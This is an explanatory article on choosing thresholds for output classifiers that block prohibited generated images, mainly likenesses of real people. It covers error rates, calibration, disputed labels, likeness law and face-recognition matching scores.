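# Choosing operating thresholds for output classifiers that enforce prohibited categories without sharp boundaries

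## What a threshold on an output classifier decides

An output classifier is a model that scores a generated text, image or video for membership in a prohibited category before the user sees it. Companies that run generative AI systems use these classifiers to enforce content rules, such as a ban on realistic pictures of real people who have not agreed to appear. The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1. The company sets a threshold, and the system blocks every output that scores at or above it and releases the rest. The threshold therefore determines how many permitted outputs the system blocks and how many prohibited ones it releases.

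### One image, from request to verdict

Suppose an operator bans photorealistic images of real people, and a user, without naming anyone, asks its image generator for a silver-haired senator taking an envelope of cash in a hotel bar.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how one commercial product handles such a request. A language model first checks the request against the company's policies, and the system refuses any request that violates them. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, then checks all the text and images going into the generator. After the generator makes the picture, the monitor checks that too, and if it finds a violation, the user gets no image. Google Cloud's image service also filters both prompts and output images, with a separate error code for a "Celebrity" block on each.

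The output check matters for requests like this one because the man in the picture may look very much like a particular politician even though nothing in the prompt refers to one.

OpenAI describes the last stage as a plain determination that the image does or does not violate policy. In many classifiers there is a number underneath. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's paper on an open image-safety model, gives the formula. The operator supplies the image and a written policy and asks whether the image violates it, and the model's answer has to begin with "Yes" or "No". The score compares the likelihoods of those two words:

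score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood that the model assigns to the word. T is a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the difference between the two words, and α is a constant that pulls the score towards one half. Take T = 1 and α = 0.1. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.7 divided by 1.0, or 0.7. (Google trained this model for sexual, dangerous and violent content. A likeness filter can also get its score by comparing faces.)

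So the senator scores 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5 the system blocks him, and with a threshold of 0.8 it releases him.

### Counting the errors

Judging a threshold requires more than one image. The table below uses invented data for 1,000 generated images, 50 of which break the rule on real people. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier gives only five different scores.

| Score | Images | Prohibited | Permitted |
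|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| near 0 | 920 | 2 | 918 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are prohibited before any filtering: 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

At a threshold of 0.7, the system blocks 40 images, of which 32 are prohibited. The other 8 are *false blocks* (false positives), permitted images that the user should have received. Another 18 prohibited images score below 0.7 and reach users. These are *misses* (false negatives).

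Three rates follow from those counts. *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of prohibited images that the system blocks (32 of 50, or 64%). The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted images that it blocks (8 of 950, or 0.84%). *Precision* is the share of blocked images that were prohibited (32 of 40, or 80%).

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the complement of precision because both count the same 8 wrongly blocked images. Those images are less than 1% of the images honest users request (the false positive rate) and 20% of the blocked images a moderator sees (the complement of precision). Both figures are accurate, so a company can report the first to its users and the second to its review team.

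Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, while recall and the false positive rate do not, as long as the prohibited images stay equally easy to spot and the permitted ones equally innocuous. *ShieldGemma 2* reports 87.6% precision and 89.7% recall for sexual content on Google's internal test set, where 39% of the images were violations. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 8%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 37% on a stream where 5% of images are violations, so nearly two of every three blocks would be mistakes. Test sets normally contain a high share of violations because this gives researchers more of them to measure. OpenAI wrote the prompts in its image evaluation to provoke violations and warns that the results do not represent production traffic.

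Here is what happens to the invented images as the threshold moves.

| Threshold | False blocks | Misses | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 32 | 36% | 0.21% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 18 | 64% | 0.84% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 8 | 84% | 1.89% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 32 | 2 | 96% | 3.37% | 60% |

Each row is an *operating point*, the pair of error rates that a given threshold produces on a given stream of outputs. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 prevents ten misses but adds ten false blocks. Lowering it further to 0.3 prevents only six more misses and adds fourteen more false blocks. With this classifier, no threshold can produce fewer errors of both kinds than another, because lowering the threshold can only add to the images blocked.

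### The ROC curve

The *ROC curve* plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with a point for every threshold. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the system blocks nothing, to the top right, where it blocks everything. The closer the curve bends to the top left corner, the better the classifier separates prohibited from permitted images.

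Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve. To get fewer misses without more false blocks, the operator needs a better classifier, which has a different curve. Suppose a second classifier, run on the same 1,000 images, catches 44 of the prohibited ones with 8 false blocks, where the first caught 32. Its recall at a false positive rate of 0.84% is 88% instead of 64%. If it also does better at 2, 18 and 32 false blocks, its whole curve lies above the old one, and the operator should switch to it regardless of the intended threshold.

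The usual one-number summary is the area under the curve, or AUC. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) explains it as the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. It measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. The classifier in the table has a high AUC of 0.97, counting ties as half, but at a threshold of 0.7 it misses more than a third of the prohibited images.

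Curves can also cross, so one classifier can be better on average but worse at the low false positive rates operators need. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised overall accuracy. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version had an average recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 15.3%. Few operators would accept blocking 15% of legitimate traffic. When the threshold was tightened to hold false positives to 1%, the reasoning version's recall dropped to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% for the version that answered directly.

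Chegini and colleagues attribute the collapse to reasoning, which pushed scores towards 0 and 1 for wrong answers as well as right ones. In one example, a harmless input had a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% after. A threshold cannot separate a mistake scored 0.99 from a correct block with the same score. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a more extreme case in a classifier for images and text, with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Moving the threshold on such a classifier would change almost none of its decisions.

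### Why the curve does not pick a point

The ROC curve does not determine which operating point is right. In Flach's account, the operator starts with an objective, something to maximise or hold within a limit. Different objectives lead to different thresholds, even on the small table above.

Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 tie on accuracy, the share of all images that the system handles correctly. Each produces 26 errors, for an accuracy of 97.4%. The tie follows from a rule in Flach that two points on the curve are equally accurate when the slope of the line between them equals the ratio of negatives to positives. Here that ratio is 950 to 50, or 19. Between the two points, recall rises by 0.20 and the false positive rate rises by about 0.0105, so the slope is also 19. Accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare, since a system that blocked nothing would be 95% accurate on these images.

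An operator could instead maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and would then choose 0.5. A cap of 1% on false positives would lead to 0.7, and a requirement to catch at least 95% of prohibited images would lead to 0.3. The classifier and its curve are the same in each case, but the operator gives different weight to each kind of error. That weighting has to come from outside the test data, ideally from an explicit estimate of the harm each kind of error does.

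Vendors often let the customer choose the threshold. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes three text settings, "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most", each of which blocks at a lower probability score than the one before. The service also computes a severity score, since a response can be very likely to count as harassment and still be mild. *FlexGuard* (2026) gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100 and suggests thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. If the operator has a small set of labelled examples, FlexGuard alternatively suggests trying every threshold on them and keeping the one with the best F1. That is a reasonable default, although F1 is not a neutral objective.

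### Ranking, calibration and the number 0.5

A score is *calibrated* when it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the outputs scored 0.7 are prohibited. The invented scores are calibrated by construction (14 of the 20 images at 0.7 are prohibited, and 18 of the 20 at 0.9). In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI claims that the scores it offers to outside developers are calibrated.

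A classifier can rank images well even if its scores don't match the probability that an image is prohibited. Suppose an engineer squares every score in the table, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. The order of the images doesn't change, so the ROC curve doesn't either. But a threshold of 0.5 now blocks 20 images instead of 60, and recall falls from 84% to 36%. The scores also can't be read as probabilities any more, since 70% of the images scored 0.49 are prohibited.

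*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, tested two widely used text classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, at a range of thresholds. F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, below the customary 0.5, and declined as the threshold rose further. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, gave less reliable probabilities than its accuracy would suggest.

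The standard measure of the problem is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Na reports 4.3% for a classifier that gives its verdict without reasoning, and 1.5% after rescaling its scores with a single temperature. A low figure can mislead when most outputs are harmless. The squared scores above have a calibration error of less than 2%, because 920 of the 1,000 images sit near zero, where squaring changes almost nothing. Squaring does distort the scores of the other 80 images, and the operator has to place the threshold among those. For a related reason, *Safety Reconstructed* also counts wrong predictions made at more than 90% confidence.

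An operator therefore has to check ranking, calibration and the operating point separately. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also separates them, tracking the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold and treating probability calibration and the area under the curve as different measurements.

### When the true label is in dispute

Every rate so far depends on the "Prohibited" and "Permitted" columns of the first table, which someone had to fill in by judging each output. When a category has a sharp boundary, this takes only care and patience. But careful people often disagree about whether a generated face is the likeness of a real person.

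Suppose a second team of reviewers looks at the ten prohibited images that scored 0.5 and decides that they show no more than a passing resemblance. The table now has 40 prohibited images instead of 50. Although the classifier and the thresholds haven't changed, recall at a threshold of 0.7 rises from 64% to 80%, and precision at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 70% to 53%. The scores are also no longer calibrated, because none of the images at 0.5 is now prohibited.

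Relabelling on this scale happened when Google's researchers re-annotated a public set of unsafe images under their own policies for *ShieldGemma 2*. The number of violations for danger and violence fell so far that they compared classifiers in those two categories mainly by the share of harmless images each one did not flag. They kept F1 for sexual content. Reviewers also disagree when they answer the same question about the same image. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate the harmfulness of 1,000 generated images with their prompts and found agreement of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect, though they had favoured images on which earlier raters were split.

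In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) calculated how much such disagreement can lower the measured performance of a toxic comment classifier. Published models reached an AUC of 0.95 against the majority label. But a hypothetical classifier that matched the majority on every comment had an AUC of only 0.73 when scored against the settled opinions of individual annotators. The shortfall comes entirely from people disagreeing, so neither a better model nor a better threshold would remove it.

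## Why "likeness of a real person" has no sharp boundary

A reviewer labelling the picture of the senator in the hotel bar may hesitate for two different reasons. The first is factual doubt, which more evidence can remove. She may not know whether the user wanted a particular politician, or whether the generator reproduced one from its training photographs. The second is vagueness. She may know exactly how the picture was made and still be unsure whether this much resemblance counts as a likeness. More evidence won't help her decide, because there is nothing left to find out about the picture.

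### Missing facts and vague words

An operator can reduce factual doubt by reading the user's earlier prompts, checking whether the user uploaded a photograph, and prompting the generator with the politician's name to see whether it produces the same face. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, use the term "indexical sufficiency" for a model's capacity to produce a particular person because it already contains information about that person. A generator that draws the politician accurately from his name alone could easily have reproduced his face from a prompt that didn't name him. If it can't draw him from his name, and the user uploaded no photograph, the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

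An artist could show vagueness on its own by blending a photograph of the politician into a photograph of a stranger in 100 small steps. The first image is plainly the politician and the last plainly isn't. Neighbouring images look the same, so nobody could defend a line between image 46 and image 47, even though everyone knows how the artist made each one. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

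Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. On his view, one image in the series is the last likeness, but the reviewers cannot know which. Kit Fine argues instead that a vague word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and that a statement using it is true only if it is true under all of them. Even if Williamson is right, no investigation would find the line, which limits how much the dispute matters to an operator. But Fine's account suggests a practical method of calculating a filter's error rates under each acceptable way of drawing the line and seeing how much they differ.

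The same question can raise both factual doubt and vagueness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts uploaded pictures by whether they show a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. A real person in a photograph has an age that a birth certificate could confirm, but a generated face has no age beyond how old it looks. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline or ambiguous cases as children. In a test on close to 4,000 images, it identified 97% of the photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. This rule is easy to defend for child safety, but it treats factual doubt and vagueness alike, and the adults it misclassifies are presumably mostly those who look young.

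### How likenesses vary

Resemblance, the most obvious dimension, covers more than faces. In *Brophy v. Almanzar*, one of the lawsuits that Bariach and colleagues review, a man complained that the rapper Cardi B's album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of sight. Face-comparison software could not have detected that likeness. A face can also resemble more than one person. The singer Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 in 2019 over a model who looked like her and wore clothes and hair like those in one of her music videos. The face was the model's own, and she had presumably agreed to appear. If a generator produces a woman who looks equally like both of them, the image alone doesn't determine whose likeness it is.

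Realism varies separately from resemblance. A good caricature exaggerates a politician's most recognisable features, so it can be easier to recognise than a blurred photograph, yet it deceives nobody. A rule that bans only photorealistic likenesses doesn't cover most caricature. But realism also comes in degrees, and generators produce many pictures that fall between a photograph and a painting. The narrower rule therefore has borderline cases in both resemblance and realism.

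Whether a picture shows a real person can also depend on context. A man with a black quiff and a white jumpsuit in a Las Vegas wedding chapel could be Elvis Presley or an Elvis impersonator, and a caption can settle which without changing the picture. Context can also identify someone when the face alone would not, for instance if the silver-haired man in the bar wears a campaign badge from a particular state. Bariach and colleagues point out that the harm in a picture may depend on context too, since a generated image of Donald Trump under arrest is more likely to mislead someone who has heard about his criminal case than someone who hasn't.

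An image does not show whether the person in it consented. In a post supporting an earlier version of the US bill discussed below, YouTube argued that platforms need notices from the people depicted, because otherwise they cannot tell an authorised replica from a harmful fake. This uncertainty is mostly factual, and a good record of who agreed to what resolves it. It is harder to decide what the consent covers. OpenAI's video app Sora let people make their likeness available to other users, and the journalist Katie Notopoulos opened hers to everyone. She then found a video of herself pregnant, made by a stranger whose whole profile consisted of women with large pregnant bellies. She had agreed to the use of her face, and any single frame might look innocent, but she recognised the video as fetish content. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, Simon Willison doubted that any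 classifier could protect people from this, given how many fetishes there are.

Recognition also depends on the viewer. Millions of people would know a prime minister's face, but a dentist's may be familiar only to his family and patients, so a reviewer in another country would approve a perfect likeness of him. Operators often restrict their rules to "public figures" for this reason, but that term is also vague, since no particular number of followers makes a local councillor or a teenager with a popular video channel a public figure.

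### What courts and legislators have tried

Courts have dealt with these questions since at least 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed. In the United States they usually come up under the right of publicity, which gives people control over the commercial use of their identity. About half the states recognise this right.

Two Californian cases show how far that right can extend beyond a likeness in the ordinary sense. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an advertising agency hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to imitate her in a car advertisement after Midler had turned it down. The federal appeals court held that "likeness" in California's statute meant a visual image, not a voice, but it let Midler sue under the state's common law because the advertisers had deliberately imitated a distinctive and widely known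 voice to sell a product. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. The same court ruled that the robot was not White's likeness under the statute, but that she could take a common-law claim to trial because the advertisement appropriated her identity.

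Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, but almost everyone who knew the programme would have recognised the reference to her. A dissenting judge, Alex Kozinski, objected that the ruling let celebrities control anything that reminded the public of them. An operator writing a policy faces the same choice between prohibiting likenesses and prohibiting anything that evokes someone's identity. The robot would be labelled differently under the two rules, and a face-matching score is of little use for enforcing the second.

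Later cases haven't produced a sharper test. In the Cardi B case, the court left the jury to decide whether the figure on the cover was "sufficiently identifiable" as the plaintiff. In a case about a coffee advertisement with an actor who resembled George Clooney, the face of a rival brand, Israel's Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness because the aim was to ridicule, not to imitate. Bariach and colleagues conclude that a consensus of viewers, rather than any one objective trait, defines likeness. Their own definition requires that the picture sufficiently identify a person and that it be likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it represents that person. Read literally, the second requirement would exclude a portrait so exact that nobody doubts who it is. They probably have in mind viewers who might take the picture for the real person.

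The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a "digital replica" as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as someone's voice or visual likeness. The definition applies only if the person did not actually appear in the work, or if the fundamental character of their appearance was materially altered. The bill's protection covers every individual, famous or not, living or dead, but after death it expires unless the heirs keep using and renewing the right. The bill excludes news, biography, commentary, satire, parody and "fleeting or negligible" uses, unless the material is sexually explicit.

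The bill excludes some borderline cases, such as a cartoon or a robot in a wig, because they are not highly realistic. Many others remain, because "highly", "readily" and "negligible" are all matters of degree. The satire exclusion is particularly awkward for an output classifier, which makes its decision before anyone has used the picture. The version of the bill introduced in May 2026 excluded replicas "produced or used" in satire, but the version that came out of committee in June excludes only those "used" in it.

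The bill also would not require most operators to run a likeness filter. It imposes liability for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, and for products that are primarily designed to replicate specific people, marketed for that purpose, or of little commercial use for anything else. A general image generator would normally not be such a product. Under the bill, voluntarily using a tool to remove content does not by itself give a company actual knowledge of a violation, which should reassure operators who worry that filtering increases their legal exposure. An operator that bans likenesses at the point of generation is mostly enforcing its own rule, so it can decide how close a resemblance must be to fall under the ban.

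Even after hearings and committee amendments, senators still disagreed about which pictures the bill's definition and exclusions would cover. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) records that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June. On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill had not become law by the end of that month. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was concerned about free speech, including whether the law could cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated pictures that Donald Trump shares. Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, called the bill the "most baked" AI bill there is.

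Denmark's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* has a shorter test, which bars anyone from making a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The protection covers everyone, including foreigners, and lasts until 50 years after death. Imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody or social criticism are exempt, unless they amount to misinformation that could seriously endanger the rights or essential interests of others. A realistic satirical video can therefore lose its exemption because of the damage it might do, without any change to the resemblance or the joke. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), explains that the law would work through the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms remove illegal content. The act was still a draft on 1 June 2026 and was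 planned to take effect on 1 July, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026).

Courts can apply words like "realistic" and "readily identifiable" because they decide one dispute at a time, after the event, with both sides arguing. A filter must classify every image within seconds, using only the image and perhaps the prompt.

### How one company's rule moved

Operators can change their rules more quickly than legislatures, and OpenAI has done so repeatedly. It used technical measures to try to prevent its DALL·E image generators, including DALL·E 3, from producing any picture of a public figure. With 4o image generation, released in ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI generally allowed pictures of adult public figures but let those who objected opt out. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and it applied its usual rules on violence, hate and erotica.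 The company said the change allowed educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

The video model Sora 2 followed in September 2025 with a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes measures to block public figures unless they had set up their likeness through the app's consent feature (first called "cameo", later "characters"). Part of the reason is that video is more convincing. OpenAI cited Sora's greater realism, motion and sound as its reason for tightening its policies relative to image generation. Over the same period, OpenAI loosened its rules for private people. It restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person at launch, but by March 2026 users could upload pictures of friends and family after attesting that those people consented.

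Dead public figures are a hard case. In October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter, Bernice King, objected to how users were portraying him. The company acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would separate public figures from historical ones, or whether families would have to ask case by case. As for her father's status, Bernice King argued that he had never held elected office and that his image was not in the public domain. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on 26 April 2026.

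A harmless, realistic picture of a living adult politician would have broken the DALL·E rule, complied with the 4o rule unless he had opted out, and broken the Sora rule unless he had opted in. Even with better face recognition, a reviewer would not have known which label to apply. An opt-out or opt-in list at least replaces a vague question ("is this person a public figure?") with a factual one ("is this person on the list?"). But when the rule changes, a test set labelled under the old rule has wrong labels, and the classifier's error rates change even if the threshold stays the same.

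### Labels from people who disagree

Even with a settled policy, the operator has to turn reviewers' opinions into labels, usually by showing each image to several people and keeping the majority's answer. An image that six of ten reviewers call a likeness then gets the same label as one that all ten recognise.

Some disagreement is noise, as when a tired reviewer presses the wrong key or would answer differently the next day. Gordon and colleagues filtered out this kind of inconsistency in their work on toxic comments, and annotators still disagreed a good deal because they held settled, differing opinions.

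Adding reviewers helps with one part of the problem. Suppose 60% of all possible reviewers would call the senator's picture a likeness. A randomly drawn panel of five would label it "permitted" by majority vote about 32% of the time, while a panel of 101 would do so about 2% of the time. A large panel reliably estimates the share of reviewers who see a likeness, but the operator still has to decide whether 60% is enough.

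A soft label keeps that share instead of rounding it off, so the senator's picture gets 0.6. The difference matters in training. If an image has label q and the classifier gives it a score p, the usual training penalty is

penalty = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p equals q. A majority label sets q to 1 and pushes the score for the senator's picture up towards 1, alongside the scores of unmistakable portraits. A soft label pulls the score towards 0.6. If training works well, the threshold then has a plain meaning: at 0.5 the system blocks images that at least half of reviewers would call a likeness, and at 0.8 it blocks those that at least four in five would.

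In 2019 Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested soft labels in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*. About 2,500 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck, giving roughly 50 judgements for each of 10,000 images. Networks trained on the full spread of answers reproduced human uncertainty better than networks trained on single labels. They also performed better on unfamiliar test images and on images altered to fool them.

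This is good evidence for soft labels in general, but it may not fully apply to likeness. The photographs were only 32 pixels wide, and much of the disagreement must have arisen because people couldn't see the animal clearly. A sharper photograph would have settled whether it was a cat, but people disagree about likeness even when the picture is sharp.

A soft label can also mix the two doubts together. A picture might get 0.5 because half the reviewers have never heard of the politician, or because they all know his face but split on whether the resemblance is close enough. Showing reviewers a reference photograph fixes the first problem but changes the task to comparing two faces, whereas "readily identifiable" suggests that a viewer should recognise the person without help. It would be better to record separate answers to whom the picture shows, if anyone, and whether the resemblance is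 close enough to count.

### One filter, three sets of error rates

Suppose an operator tests a filter on 100 images. Reviewers agree that 40 are clearly likenesses of real people and that 40 clearly are not. The other 20 are borderline, meaning that reviewers disagree about them even when they know all the facts. The filter flags 38 of the clear likenesses, 2 of the clear non-likenesses and 10 of the borderline images.

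If the operator counts the borderline images as likenesses, the filter catches 48 of 60 likenesses, a recall of 80%, and wrongly flags 2 of 40 permitted images, a false positive rate of 5%. If the operator counts them as permitted, the filter catches 38 of 40 likenesses (95%) and wrongly flags 12 of 60 permitted images (20%). If the operator drops the borderline images from the test, recall is 95% and the false positive rate is 5%.

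Dropping them gives the best figure in each column, and a vendor could report 95% and 5% quite honestly. It is also the least informative choice for setting a threshold. Suppose the operator raises or lowers the threshold a little, and only the borderline images are affected:

| Borderline images flagged | Counted as likenesses: recall / false positive rate | Counted as permitted: recall / false positive rate | Dropped: recall / false positive rate |
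|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 70% / 5% | 95% / 10% | 95% / 5% |
| 10 of 20 | 80% / 5% | 95% / 20% | 95% / 5% |
| 16 of 20 | 90% / 5% | 95% / 30% | 95% / 5% |

All three thresholds look identical when the borderline images are left out, even though the choice among them changes the outcome for 12 in every 100 images. If the borderline images count as likenesses, the lowest threshold is best because it catches more likenesses without blocking any more permitted images. If they are permitted, the highest is best because it blocks fewer permitted images without missing any more likenesses. The test data can't determine which threshold is best, because that depends on whether the operator wants to count the borderline images as likenesses.

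Soft labels give figures between those from hard labels. Suppose each borderline image has a soft label of 0.5, so it counts as half a likeness and half a permitted image. At the original threshold, the filter catches 43 of 50 likenesses (86%) and wrongly flags 7 of 50 permitted images (14%). If the 10 borderline images it flags have soft labels of 0.7 and the 10 it releases have 0.3, recall rises to 90% and the false positive rate falls to 10%, because the filter is flagging the images that more reviewers recognise. The hard-label figures would be the same in both cases. Counting an image as seven-tenths of a likeness assumes that blocking it does three-tenths of the harm of blocking a clearly permitted image, which may not be true. An operator that can directly estimate how harmful each error is should use those estimates instead.

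## How face recognition turns resemblance into a score

To decide whether the silver-haired senator is a likeness of a real politician, an operator can use a face matcher to compare his face with photographs of the people on a *protected list*, the people whose likenesses the filter has to detect. Engineers developed face matchers to tell whether two photographs show the same person, which is a question with a true answer. A likeness filter uses them for the vaguer question of whether a generated face looks enough like a real one to count.

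### From a picture to a number

*AIFR* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recognising faces that image generators have altered, uses a common matcher called ArcFace. ArcFace's software finds the face and marks five points on it, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates and scales the picture so that those points fall in standard positions, which lines up a tilted head with an upright one, and resizes the face to 112 by 112 pixels.

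Next, a neural network converts the small picture into an *embedding*, a list of 512 numbers. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by person, adjusting it until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers do not represent simple features such as the length of the nose.

The matcher then compares two embeddings, a and b, by their *cosine similarity*:

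similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow, the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

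Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and the senator's was (0.6, 0.8, 0). A politician with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against him, and one with (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48. (Each arrow has length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing.) Real scores between strangers tend to be lower. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025), which creates artificial people for training matchers, accepts only reference faces with a similarity below 0.3, to keep the people distinct.

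The operator computes and stores embeddings for the protected list once. The filter then compares every generated face with all of them and, as the last step, blocks the image if the highest score reaches the threshold. Dai and colleagues note that Meta has tried something similar on advertisements that misuse famous faces, comparing the faces in suspect ads with public figures' profile pictures.

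### Two overlapping sets of scores

Two photographs of one person rarely score 1, because lighting, age, pose and expression all change the embedding, and two photographs of different people sometimes score well above 0. Plotting the scores of many pairs therefore gives two humps with overlapping tails, one at low scores for different people and one at high scores for the same person. Wherever the operator puts the threshold, some different-person pairs will probably score above it. The *false match rate* is the share of different-person pairs that do. Some same-person pairs will score below the threshold, and the matcher will miss them.

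Suppose different-person scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and same-person scores follow one with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.35, the false match rate is about 1 in 11,000, and the matcher misses 0.6% of same-person pairs. At 0.40, the false match rate drops to about 1 in 165,000, and the misses rise to 2.3%. A small change in the threshold has a large effect on false matches because the threshold sits far out in the tail of the different-person curve. Real tails don't follow a neat curve, so an operator has to measure them.

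*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities that two photographs match. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. The right threshold often changes between versions of the same product, so an operator that replaces its matching software has to choose the threshold again.

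### A test on a police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the trade-off on photographs of real people. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that UK police use to search the Police National Database. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The pictures were custody-style portraits, casual photographs taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

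The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 reference images, nearly all of them custody photographs of other people. In 3,513 searches, the database held a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was wrong.

Two rates summarise the results. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that return somebody.

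With no threshold at all, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Police can work this way because officers look through the list of candidates. An automatic filter can't, because a search without a threshold always returns someone, even for a face that resembles nobody on the list. It needs a threshold, and the laboratory reports results for five:

| Threshold | Wrong person returned (FPIR) | Right person found (TPIR) |
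|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 raises the TPIR by 5.5 percentage points and the FPIR by only 0.2, whereas lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 raises the TPIR by 0.3 points and the FPIR by 19.5. Few operators would want to go below 0.80 with a database of this size. The FPIR of zero at 0.90 comes from a limited number of searches, so the true rate may be slightly higher. The overall figures also combine demographic groups whose rates differ greatly.

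The test conditions were also easier than those a filter would face. The pictures were in focus and cropped to the head and shoulders, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. When a search gave an odd result, the testers could mark the eyes by hand and run it again. They did this for 28 pictures, and in some of them the software had matched a small face in the background instead of the volunteer's. Generated images often contain several faces, and nobody would be there to correct such errors in a filter that runs on every image.

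### Twins and lookalikes

The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. When the software compared one twin with the other, the scores fell in the range typical of two photographs of the same person. But it never misidentified either twin as the other, presumably because each twin's own reference photograph scored even higher. The National Physical Laboratory left comparisons between the twins out of its false positive figures.

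If one twin is a protected politician and the other is a plumber, a likeness filter would usually have no photograph of the plumber that could outrank the politician's. It would probably block a picture of the plumber, because the matcher measures only how much two faces resemble each other and has no other information about whose they are.

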